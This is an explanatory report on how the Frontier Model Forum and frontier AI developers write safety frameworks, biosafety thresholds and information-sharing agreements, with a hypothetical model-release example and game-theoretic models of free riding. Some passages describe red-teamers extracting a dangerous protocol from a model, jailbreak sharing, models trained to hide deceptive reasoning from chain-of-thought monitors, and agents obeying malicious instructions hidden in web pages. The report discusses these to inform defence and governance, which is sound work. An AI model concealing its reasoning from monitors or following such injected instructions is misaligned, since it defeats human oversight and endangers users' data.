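# How AI industry bodies write safety standards, and what they cannot do alone

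## Industry bodies, safety standards and responsible scaling policies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable to date. Since 2023, a small number of these companies have written rules for managing the most severe harms their models could cause, mainly by helping someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. No law required such rules when the first appeared. The companies have since refined them through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and parts of their approach have entered legislation.

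An industry body, or consortium, is an organisation that competing firms fund and govern to pursue a shared purpose. It usually produces voluntary standards, which are written descriptions of required or recommended practice that no law obliges a firm to follow. A developer's own rules are called a safety framework, a published document that states which severe risks the company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. The original form was the responsible scaling policy, which makes further development or release of a model conditional on safeguards, meaning measures that reduce risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both published texts on the idea in September 2023. Anthropic also calls its own framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

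### Policies, guidance, formal standards and laws

People use the word "standard" loosely for documents of very different force.

| Document | Who writes it | Who must follow it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy, such as a safety framework | The developer | The developer, until it changes the text | Its own staff, and any outsider it invites |
| Industry body's best-practice document | The body's staff and experts from member firms | Nobody | Nobody |
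| Formal standard (ISO, CEN-CENELEC) | Expert committees, with national standards bodies voting on drafts | Nobody, unless a law or a contract calls for it | Often a certification firm that the company pays |
| Law | A legislature, with regulators filling in detail | Every firm within its scope | A regulator, a prosecutor or a court |

A company policy can be the most detailed of the four and also the easiest to undo. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had dropped a central guarantee about new model releases, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. A developer can make its policy more credible by bringing in an external auditor to check whether the company follows the policy or whether the policy is adequate. The developer usually decides whether to have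 an audit and how much the auditor sees.

Formal standards come from organisations dedicated to writing them. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works through national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, partly at the European Commission's request. Following one of their standards is normally optional, but under European law, once the Commission has officially listed a standard as matching a legal requirement, regulators presume that a company following it meets that requirement. Thomas points out that the EU's AI Act leaves technical standard-setting to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. Formal standards still differ from an industry body's own guidance in their procedure, which includes national votes and public comment, and in the legal weight they can carry.

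Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model, to decide which frontier AI companies their laws cover. EU law singles out models at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, while California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). California also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which companies first did voluntarily, though each company still writes most of the contents itself.

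### The if-then logic of a responsible scaling policy

A responsible scaling policy is a set of conditional promises. The developer names a threat, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. It then runs a capability assessment to test whether a particular model has reached that threshold. If the model has, the developer applies the stronger safeguards, or holds the model back if they are not ready or do not work. The Frontier Model Forum lists much the same parts as the core of any framework (risk identification, thresholds, assessments and mitigations) and adds governance, meaning the internal procedures and outside reviews that check that the other parts are carried out properly.

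Conditional commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on them. A developer that thinks its models will never help a bioterrorist gives up little by promising to act if a model does.

Suppose a company called Halden is finishing a model called Petrel. Halden's policy covers the threat of a person with an ordinary biology degree producing a dangerous virus. A model crosses the policy's threshold if it gives such a person "substantially more help" than a search engine and textbooks would.

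Halden begins with a quick screening test. A real example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, on troubleshooting practical work with viruses. The biosecurity group SecureBio built it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Petrel outscores most of the virologists Halden pays to answer the same questions. That is worrying, but a high score does not show whether a novice could use the model's answers to succeed in the lab. So Halden runs an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance. Forty volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure, half with Petrel and half with only a web browser. Thirteen of the twenty with Petrel succeed, compared with four of the twenty without it. Halden's safety committee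 concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.

The "then" half of the promise now applies. Halden trains Petrel to refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens and installs a monitoring system that blocks suspicious conversations. It also tightens access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run Petrel without monitoring and could probably train the refusals away. Halden then hires specialists to defeat these defences, and they extract a usable protocol in nine days. Halden postpones the release, repairs the gap and hires a second team. That team fails after three weeks, so Petrel goes on sale. If the second team had also succeeded, the policy would have kept Petrel off the market. A strict version would also have stopped Halden from training anything more capable until its safeguards were strong enough.

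Halden made every judgment in this story itself, including the choice of threat, the word "substantially", the size of the trial and the number of weeks that counted as a pass. If seven volunteers had succeeded with Petrel instead of thirteen, one committee could have decided that the threshold had been crossed and another could have attributed the difference to chance, and both would have been following the policy as written. Shared guidance can reduce this discretion somewhat. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about a core biosafety threshold. The brief concerns the point at which a model's abilities in biology "may require" further assessment, stronger safeguards or both, wording that still leaves the decision to the developer.

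### The Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. Five days later, four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Forum. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* treats the launch as making the pledge more credible. The timing suggests that the four companies had planned the Forum before they made the pledge, since rivals could hardly have agreed on it in five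 days.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and the membership has not grown since. The Forum's *Membership* page lists the same six firms that its executive director, Chris Meserole, named in his June 2026 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Inflection, the seventh signatory at the White House, is not a member. All six members are American, and none of the Chinese developers belongs. Thomas's claim that every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI is a member is therefore wrong for the world, though roughly right for the United States.

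Eligibility for the Frontier Model Forum depends on the definition of a frontier model, which has loosened. The founders' joint launch announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as those exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that would have excluded every model then in existence. The Forum's *Our mission* now requires a general-purpose model to outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company several months behind the leaders can pass this test, and some Chinese developers probably would.

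Besides showing capability, an applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must give evidence of safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and of support for outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also agree to take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years. In effect, a firm needs something close to a safety framework to join. The Forum's criteria do not specify how strict the framework must be or what happens if the firm later weakens it.

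The Frontier Model Forum gives itself three mandates: identify best practices and support the development of standards, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Its output under the first consists of issue briefs, technical reports and comments on other bodies' drafts, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the second, it now manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founding firms and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. For the third, all its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole describes the agreement as voluntary.

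The Frontier Model Forum's members control it, with each voting member appointing one director, according to the Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced by the non-profit database Siviq. All six directors in the Forum's annual report come from member firms. Most of them work in policy or global affairs, so technical knowledge has to come from working groups below the board. The founders promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, and an older version of the Forum's *Our mission* described one that would include academics and civil society. The current version does not mention the board.

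The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Such groups may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and Meserole declined in the June testimony to argue for particular policy measures. So although the Forum knows a great deal about safety frameworks, it does not campaign for laws that would make them binding. Its members can still lobby for or against such laws themselves.

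The Frontier Model Forum is also small. It reports revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, and members' fees fund its operations. In the year to June 2024 it spent only about $1.03 million, roughly a fifth of it on legal fees, according to the tax return that Siviq reproduces. That may not be typical, because it was a start-up year in which the director arrived in October 2023 and the first other employee in March 2024. Still, a budget of this size can pay for workshops and reports but not for inspectors at six of the largest AI developers in the world.

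The Forum issues guidance, but its published terms give it no power to penalise members. Its admission criteria do not mention fines, suspension or expulsion, and its news announcements from 2023 to early 2026 record no action against any firm. Its bylaws may allow expulsion, as those of many associations do. An expelled developer would lose its seat in the working groups but could still sell its models.

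Thomas compares the Forum with a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes rules for its members and can penalise them, usually under a government agency's supervision. One such body in the United States, FINRA, writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers must join FINRA to trade, and it can fine them or bar them permanently. Its budget of $1.3 billion is more than four hundred times the Forum's revenue. Thomas says the Forum lacks FINRA's statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and wants Congress to provide all three. Under that proposal, if Halden had released Petrel without finishing the required tests, the Forum could have suspended the model and fined the company, neither of which it can do today. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all members of the Forum, have meanwhile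 been planning a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The Forum has no penalties or compulsory membership, so it can do little about free riders, firms that benefit from others' compliance with a standard while avoiding the burden of complying themselves. A free rider might be a rival that never joined or a member that quietly does less than the guidance recommends. How much this matters depends partly on what competing developers can write from inside their companies that outsiders could not, on which other developers and lawmakers adopt the result, and on what an industry body cannot do alone, however good its documents are.

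## Who drafted the standards, and from what knowledge

### The first frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR developed the idea of a safety framework before the Frontier Model Forum wrote about it. METR, then named ARC Evals, published its primer in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which it labelled a beta. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

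The Frontier Model Forum already existed when these documents appeared, but the first brief on safety frameworks in *Publications*, its dated list of output, is from November 2024, nearly fourteen months after Anthropic's policy.

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks, which is wrong if it means the Forum invented them. In its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, the Forum more accurately credits the first frameworks to Anthropic and OpenAI and an initial primer to METR.

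The Frontier Model Forum probably made safety frameworks easier to write. The early frameworks gave different names to similar things (Google's "critical capability levels" are roughly what Anthropic calls "capability thresholds"), and a company starting from scratch would have had to work out for itself which differences mattered. The Forum listed the common parts, compared how its members handle them, and wrote guidance on putting them into practice. It is less clear that the Forum persuaded anyone to adopt a framework. It counted twelve major developers with one by April 2025, but many developers had promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, six months before the Forum's first brief on the subject.

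The Forum did not write the first standard of its kind, perhaps because it needs wording that six competitors will accept, while a single company can publish a policy once its own management agrees. The Forum has often looked for that wording in what the six had already published. Its advantage is that it can ask all six the same question and compare their answers.

### How the Forum drafts

The Frontier Model Forum's work on biology shows its method most fully. In an August 2024 progress update, the Forum reported that it had an internal standing group of biosafety experts and had begun holding workshops with biosecurity researchers from academia, industry and government. The annual report describes bi-monthly working groups in which internal and outside experts discussed threat models (accounts of who might attack and how), evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. These discussions contributed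 to three issue briefs: a classification of biosafety tests in December 2024, a scheme for reporting test results in March 2025 and a common threshold in May 2025.

Issue briefs are short and provisional. Of the eighteen that the Frontier Model Forum published up to July 2026, five have "preliminary" in the title. Longer technical reports develop the same subjects. The Forum published four between April and August 2025, on capability assessments, risk taxonomy and thresholds, mitigations, and third-party assessments, and one on cyber risks in February 2026. It moved from a first brief on thresholds to a technical report in about four months. The Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) came out in February, the biosafety brief in May and the technical report in June.

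The Forum then takes this material to other bodies that are drafting standards. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter about a planned American standard for testing and validating AI, the Frontier Model Forum offers its members' technical expertise and the consensus it has already built among them.

Members' experts can draw on tests that outsiders have never seen, but much of what they know is not published. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts evaluation results into those a developer should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts and those it should keep to itself, because a detailed report on what a model can do with pathogens could also show an attacker what to try. In the Forum's cyber work, experts review all materials before publication, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*.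 These precautions are reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether a passage is missing because it was dangerous or because a member disliked it.

### A shared threshold for biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, starts with the kinds of threshold a developer could use. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack, measures what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably. Most developers have settled on thresholds between these two, based on what a model can do or whether it would help someone carry out a specified attack.

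The Forum found that its members' frameworks typically contain slight variations on the question of whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". The table shows whom each member has in mind and the baseline it compares the model with. Meta's and Microsoft's baselines come from the Forum's June 2025 report.

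| Developer | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Online resources as of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | The threshold names no baseline |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
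| Microsoft | Someone with a science or engineering education ("high") or a low-skilled actor ("critical") | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

These differences seem larger than "slight variations". OpenAI would probably class someone with a bachelor's degree in chemistry as a novice, while Microsoft would class them as a medium-skilled actor. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, while Meta compares its model with rivals' current ones, so a model with the same test results could exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

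The Forum acknowledges most of this. It lists the choice of baseline as an open question, and it notes that developers still have to use their own judgment about words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which makes it hard to compare one company's results with another's. (It also states that all the thresholds contain a word of this kind, although the Meta entry in its own appendix does not.)

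All six frameworks were public and the brief's footnotes mostly cite them, so a careful outsider could have compiled the same comparison without access to company secrets.

Inside experience seems to matter more in the pages on evidence, where the Forum advises developers not to rely on any single test because one result will rarely settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. It suggests identifying where someone building a weapon would normally get stuck, such as acquiring materials or troubleshooting a procedure, and testing whether the model helps much more than other resources at each point. The Forum considers red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of a model, suited to testing whether the model can generate or judge ideas for a weapon. Uplift studies can use ordinary volunteers, so they are better for finding out whether non-experts get past a failed experiment.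 Benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks are more useful for testing whether the model can do biological research by itself.

People who have run many such tests are well placed to give this advice, but the Forum gives it without describing the experience behind it. The brief contains no test results, no figures for a study's cost or number of participants, and no example of a safeguard that failed. A company new to uplift studies would learn that it should run one, but would have to work out for itself how large to make it.

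The Forum treats a crossed threshold as a reason for further decisions, not as a bar on release, because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon: an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

The Forum reports full consensus only on the danger of helping low-skilled attackers. Yet four of its six members also have thresholds for helping experts. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have them for helping trained scientists produce novel or especially dangerous weapons, and Anthropic has one for state programmes with expert teams. Readers cannot tell from the brief whether Amazon and Google objected to a common threshold for experts, thought it premature or never discussed it. The Forum's list of publications contains no minutes, earlier drafts or dissenting notes, so for every document it has published, outsiders can see what all six companies accepted but not what any of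 them vetoed.

### Baselines and acceptable risk

The June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds covers severe risks in general. The Forum proposes that a risk belongs in a safety framework if the model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too fast or be too permanent to fix afterwards. The Forum sees growing agreement that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons qualify, along with advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. But it says only that every member covers at least two of these three areas, which is weaker than agreement on all three.

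The Forum found that its members' frameworks usually follow the if-then logic already described. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the decision to release it or train it further depends heavily on single words. In their published frameworks, OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately" mitigate it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively" reduce potential harms. The Forum's report does not describe an actual release decision, so it does not show what any company treated as sufficient in practice.

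The hardest problem in the report is choosing the baseline. In the uplift study by the imaginary company Halden, thirteen of the twenty volunteers who used its model Petrel succeeded, compared with four of the twenty who had only a web browser. But volunteers with a web browser can now open a rival's chatbot. If Halden lets the comparison group do this, perhaps eleven of them succeed. Petrel's advantage then shrinks from nine volunteers to two, and Halden can truthfully report that its model adds little, even though Petrel is just as capable as before.

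If every developer measures this way, each release raises the baseline for the next. No single model adds much, but a novice's chance of making a weapon keeps rising. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed in, say, 2023 avoids it, but once less careful developers have released models as capable as Petrel, Halden would still have to pay for strong safeguards even though an attacker could use one of the other models. The Forum doubts that developers could keep to a fixed baseline without an industry-wide or international standard.

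Several members combine the two approaches. Anthropic measures a model's abilities against a 2023 baseline, but it may reconsider its required safeguards if another developer reaches the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it promises to remain more cautious than that developer and to call for regulation. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment if it announces the change, confirms that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than its competitors. Google says its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them too.

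The report is probably most useful because it lets readers compare these clauses. At least three of the six members have reserved the right to adjust their standards according to what rivals do. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the rest of the industry and share enough about their safeguards for others to check. That would help if the industry's standards were already good, but if those standards slipped, every developer could lower its own and still keep the promise.

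The Forum does not say how much risk is acceptable. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. That threshold defines how severe an event must be, but not how probable it may become before a developer has to stop. The Forum writes that the final decision needs public discussion, a wide range of contributors and suitable governance, which is a fair position for an industry body and arguably the only proper one. In the meantime, its members make the decision themselves every time they release a model.

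### What members tell each other in private

Neither of these documents includes details of failed safeguards, which the Forum's members exchange in private. Before the members had a formal agreement, the Forum arranged briefings on work that one of them had already published. For example, when Anthropic published several ways to get around a model's refusals, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum then spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to determine what members could share and under what legal protections.

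The March 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse) and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously. Under an agreement like this, Halden could have shared the method its hired specialists used to get a dangerous protocol out of Petrel, and its competitors could have tried it on their own models within days.

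A company cannot create such a channel by itself, so a consortium has a better claim to the "first-of-its-kind" label here than it does for safety frameworks. However, the agreement allows sharing only among the Forum's members, even though the Forum's mandate to help share information extends to governments and civil society.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year of the agreement. The Forum had also used the agreement to write practice documents on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity (questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask) and to build datasets for testing the responses. It planned to try sharing with companies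 outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

These practice documents may be the best example of a standard that only insiders could write. A developer can learn from its own logs which innocent-looking questions attackers ask, and from its competitors' logs which ones it has missed. But the Forum had not published the documents at the time of the update, and it gave no count of the items shared and no example of a flaw that a company fixed as a result. All the evidence that the channel works comes from the Forum, which runs it. The claim is plausible, since companies would have little reason to keep exchanging jailbreaks that did not help them, but outsiders cannot judge how much difference the exchange has made.

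### Sharing about distillation

The channel attracted wider attention in April 2026 because of a more commercial problem, adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. It becomes adversarial when a company does it against the other developer's terms of service, often by disguising who is asking. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. Sharing helps because a company that spreads its questions over hundreds of accounts and several American providers may look unremarkable to each of them. The providers would notice a single campaign only by comparing account details or patterns of use.

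A sceptic could conclude that the Forum's members cooperate most readily when protecting their own products, and the timing offers some support for this. According to Meserole's written testimony, Google and OpenAI published material on distillation on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did so on 23 February. The Forum published its brief on the subject the same day as Anthropic. By contrast, the Forum took more than a year from its launch to publish anything on safety frameworks, though it was then a new organisation with hardly any staff.

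The Forum's members appear to have cooperated more on jailbreaks than on distillation. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, which was about detection. On jailbreaks, the members had exchanged whole collections, and the agreement had already produced joint guidance on how models should respond to risky prompts. Meserole had some reason to stress the legal obstacles, because he was asking for clearer guidance on antitrust law. But his on-the-record testimony to Congress about his own organisation deserves more weight than an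 anonymous description of the same work.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* goes further and says American companies are not collaborating at all to stop distillation. Its authors contributed to a bill that would loosen the antitrust limits, so they too had an interest in showing that companies cooperated little.

It is also hard to separate commercial motives from safety motives in either case. A company that receives a rival's list of jailbreaks gets free testing of its own product. Distillation is both a commercial and a safety problem because, according to Just Security, a model's safeguards do not reliably pass to the copy along with its abilities. The record does suggest that members share most easily when the information helps the recipient and sharing it does little harm to the sender. That describes jailbreaks well, but not the cost of a safeguard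 or a decision to release a model despite a worrying test result, and the Forum has not reported any exchange about either of those.

### The briefs of 2026

In January 2026 the Forum turned to chain-of-thought monitorability. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have its staff or another model check this text for signs of deception or dangerous plans. Monitorability is the degree to which the text reveals them. Training can reduce it, for instance by teaching a model to leave out incriminating steps. Developers control the training and often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so they can study the problem more directly than anyone else. They also have a reason to coordinate, since a company that accepted worse performance to keep reasoning readable might fall behind one that did not.

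The brief on agents came out on 3 June 2026, and Meserole summarised it at the hearing the next day. It relies more on ordinary computer security. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools. The Forum divides an agent into the model, the "harness" of software around it, the computing environment where it runs and the outside tools it can use. Failures of the model and the harness are hard to predict. An agent that reads a web page might follow a malicious instruction hidden in it, and testing cannot rule this out. The environment and the tools allow firmer controls. If the system blocks all outgoing messages, the agent cannot leak a file, whatever instructions it read on the web page.

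For riskier uses, Meserole himself advised against giving any one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. That combination helps an attacker steal data through the agent. He accepted that this restriction makes agents less useful. Security specialists outside the frontier developers could have written much of this guidance, and the Forum itself maintains that advanced AI does not require wholly new security practices.

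The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, mainly defines the three terms in its title. The Forum argues that people confuse them, and that the confusion leads to badly designed rules. It describes reporting as typically one-way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed period after something has gone wrong. Response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and starts as soon as someone has identified the incident. The distinction is sensible, and it also shows how limited the Forum's own role is. One developer can use the Forum's channel to warn another about a weakness, but doing so does not notify a regulator.

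### Why formal standards came later

The established standards bodies did not write the first rules for frontier AI, despite their decades of experience in managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which is meant for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

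Part of the explanation is speed. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, reviews its own every three to twelve. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a second generation of their frameworks by mid-2025, less than two years after the first framework appeared.

A manufacturer that follows a typical risk standard also begins by identifying what its product is for and where people will use it. The maker of an infusion pump can do this, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot, because the same model may write advertisements for one customer and help another design proteins. ISO 31000 leaves the choice of technique to its users. Other ISO and IEC standards describe particular techniques in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues found that researchers have barely examined whether these work for frontier AI.

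The companies' frameworks filled some of these gaps. Anthropic and Microsoft run a quick check for warning signs and carry out a full assessment only if they find some, which general risk standards rarely mention. Some frameworks also provide for reporting serious incidents and for stress-testing by outsiders. A company has to decide such things when it has a model to release and a limited number of people to test it, so it is not surprising that developers addressed them before the committees did.

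Writing the frameworks quickly left gaps, however. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to leave risk undefined, give little justification for their thresholds, and do not explain how a test score translates into the likelihood or severity of harm. Developers that use several kinds of evidence often do not say how they combine them. Most frameworks are also vague about whether the people responsible for managing risk will have enough staff and money, which the ISO standards treat as a basic requirement. Ziosi and colleagues compared only published texts, and they acknowledge that a company may have justified its thresholds well in an internal document.

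They propose combining the two traditions, and an attempt is under way. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a formal framework for the unique risks of frontier AI (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). INCITS, a committee that ANSI accredits to write information-technology standards, is responsible for the work. Meserole endorsed the project in the announcement. The invitation came almost three years after Anthropic published its policy.

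The committee may find the frameworks' thresholds harder to improve than their vocabulary. In aviation, regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can work with such a figure because they have long records of how often components fail. In its June 2025 report, the Forum gave the lack of comparable records as a reason why estimates of AI risk remain mostly qualitative. To set a similar limit for a frontier model, a standards committee would need to know how often safeguards fail and how much harm follows. Developers hold much of the evidence on how often safeguards fail.

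## Economic theory of voluntary standards among rivals

Frontier developers have the inside knowledge to write a safety standard, but they also need a reason to write one. Following a standard takes money and time, and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Economists have studied the same problem among polluting companies and among countries negotiating environmental treaties, and some now model AI developers.

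### Why rivals cooperate

The simplest motive is to avoid duplicated work. If five developers each design their own uplift study, they pay five times for much the same expertise. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a trade association's code can spread useful practices, and that members learn more from each other when they meet to administer it. A practice that benefits whoever adopts it needs no enforcement, but it is harder to explain why a developer would voluntarily adopt a safeguard that delays a release and mostly protects other people.

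Firms also cooperate because outsiders have trouble telling them apart. When one company has an accident, customers, insurers and legislators may think worse of the whole industry. In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett called this shared standing a "reputation commons", comparing it to fisheries and pastures that many people use and any of them can ruin.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured the effect in the American chemical industry, using share prices after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before December 1984, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. That month, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and afterwards the average loss was about 1.1%. The loss became negligible once the industry had a safety programme, Responsible Care, but members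 got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. Barnett and King leave open whether losses of this size were enough to motivate the programme. They think companies were more worried about another large accident.

Frontier developers probably share a reputation in a similar way. Most frontier AI laws select companies by training compute rather than safety record, so a new law passed after one developer's accident would probably bind careful developers too. But a shared reputation gives developers a stronger incentive to appear safe than to improve safety. Barnett and King point out that an industry can also protect its standing through joint lobbying or advertising.

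A standard may also forestall a law. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes the view that companies set up such programmes to persuade people that the problem is already being dealt with. Potoski and Prakash find this plausible for some programmes, but they care more about whether a programme changes what companies do, since one that began as a way to avoid regulation can become serious later.

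In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. If a standard removes the threat of a law, it may also remove the members' main reason to follow it.

### Five developers and one standard

In a hypothetical example, five developers agree on a safety standard that costs each of them 10 to follow. Each developer that follows it makes a damaging accident less likely, which saves every developer, itself included, 4 in expected losses. Following the standard therefore leaves a developer 6 worse off, whatever the others do, even though each would be 10 better off if all five followed it than if none did.

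| Developers following | Gain to each follower | Gain to each non-follower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five follow, each saves 20, pays 10 and comes out 10 ahead. But if Halden quietly stops, it still saves 16 from the other four and pays nothing. It avoids a cost of 10 and gives up a saving of only 4, so it is better off by 6, however many others follow. If every developer reasons this way, nobody follows the standard and none of them gains anything. This is free riding, and it can happen even if nobody is malicious or doubts that the standard works.

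A smaller group may still hold together. Three followers gain 2 each. If one leaves, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they have good reason to quit as well. The one that left then gets nothing instead of 2, and if it foresees this, it stays. A group of five lacks this deterrent, because when Halden leaves, the other four still gain 6 each and would rather continue than quit. Even if a second developer also leaves, Halden gets 12, more than the 10 it had as a member.

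The group of three is stable, but the five developers together gain only 30, compared with 50 if all followed the standard. The two outsiders do nothing and get 24 of the 30, so each developer would prefer to be an outsider, and the negotiations could fail for that reason alone.

Countries that negotiate environmental treaties face much the same problem, because no outside authority can enforce the treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements can do little better than no cooperation when many countries share the resource. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, stable agreements in the literature's basic model have no more than three signatories, although adding international trade can significantly increase that number.

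The number three depends on the savings assumed. If each follower saves every developer only 2.2, four followers would lose money, so the standard needs all five. Each of them knows that leaving would end the standard, so all five stay, but they gain only 1 each. In this kind of model, a large group holds together most easily when its members gain little by staying together.

A penalty could keep all five developers complying when more is at stake. If the others have a 0.3 probability of catching Halden when it cheats, the penalty has to exceed 20, twice the cost of following the standard, because 0.3 times 20 equals the 6 that Halden gains by cheating. If better detection raises the probability to 0.6, a penalty above 10 is enough. An industry body may be unable to impose either amount, since a firm that joined voluntarily can usually resign.

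### Clubs and their rewards

Potoski and Prakash suggest that a voluntary programme can work as a club. A club good, such as a golf course, is something that many people can use at once but non-members can be kept from using. A respected label is a club good if only members can use it, and customers who value safety but cannot inspect a model can look for the label. Safer AI is not a club good, because Halden's competitors benefit from Halden's safeguards whether they join or not.

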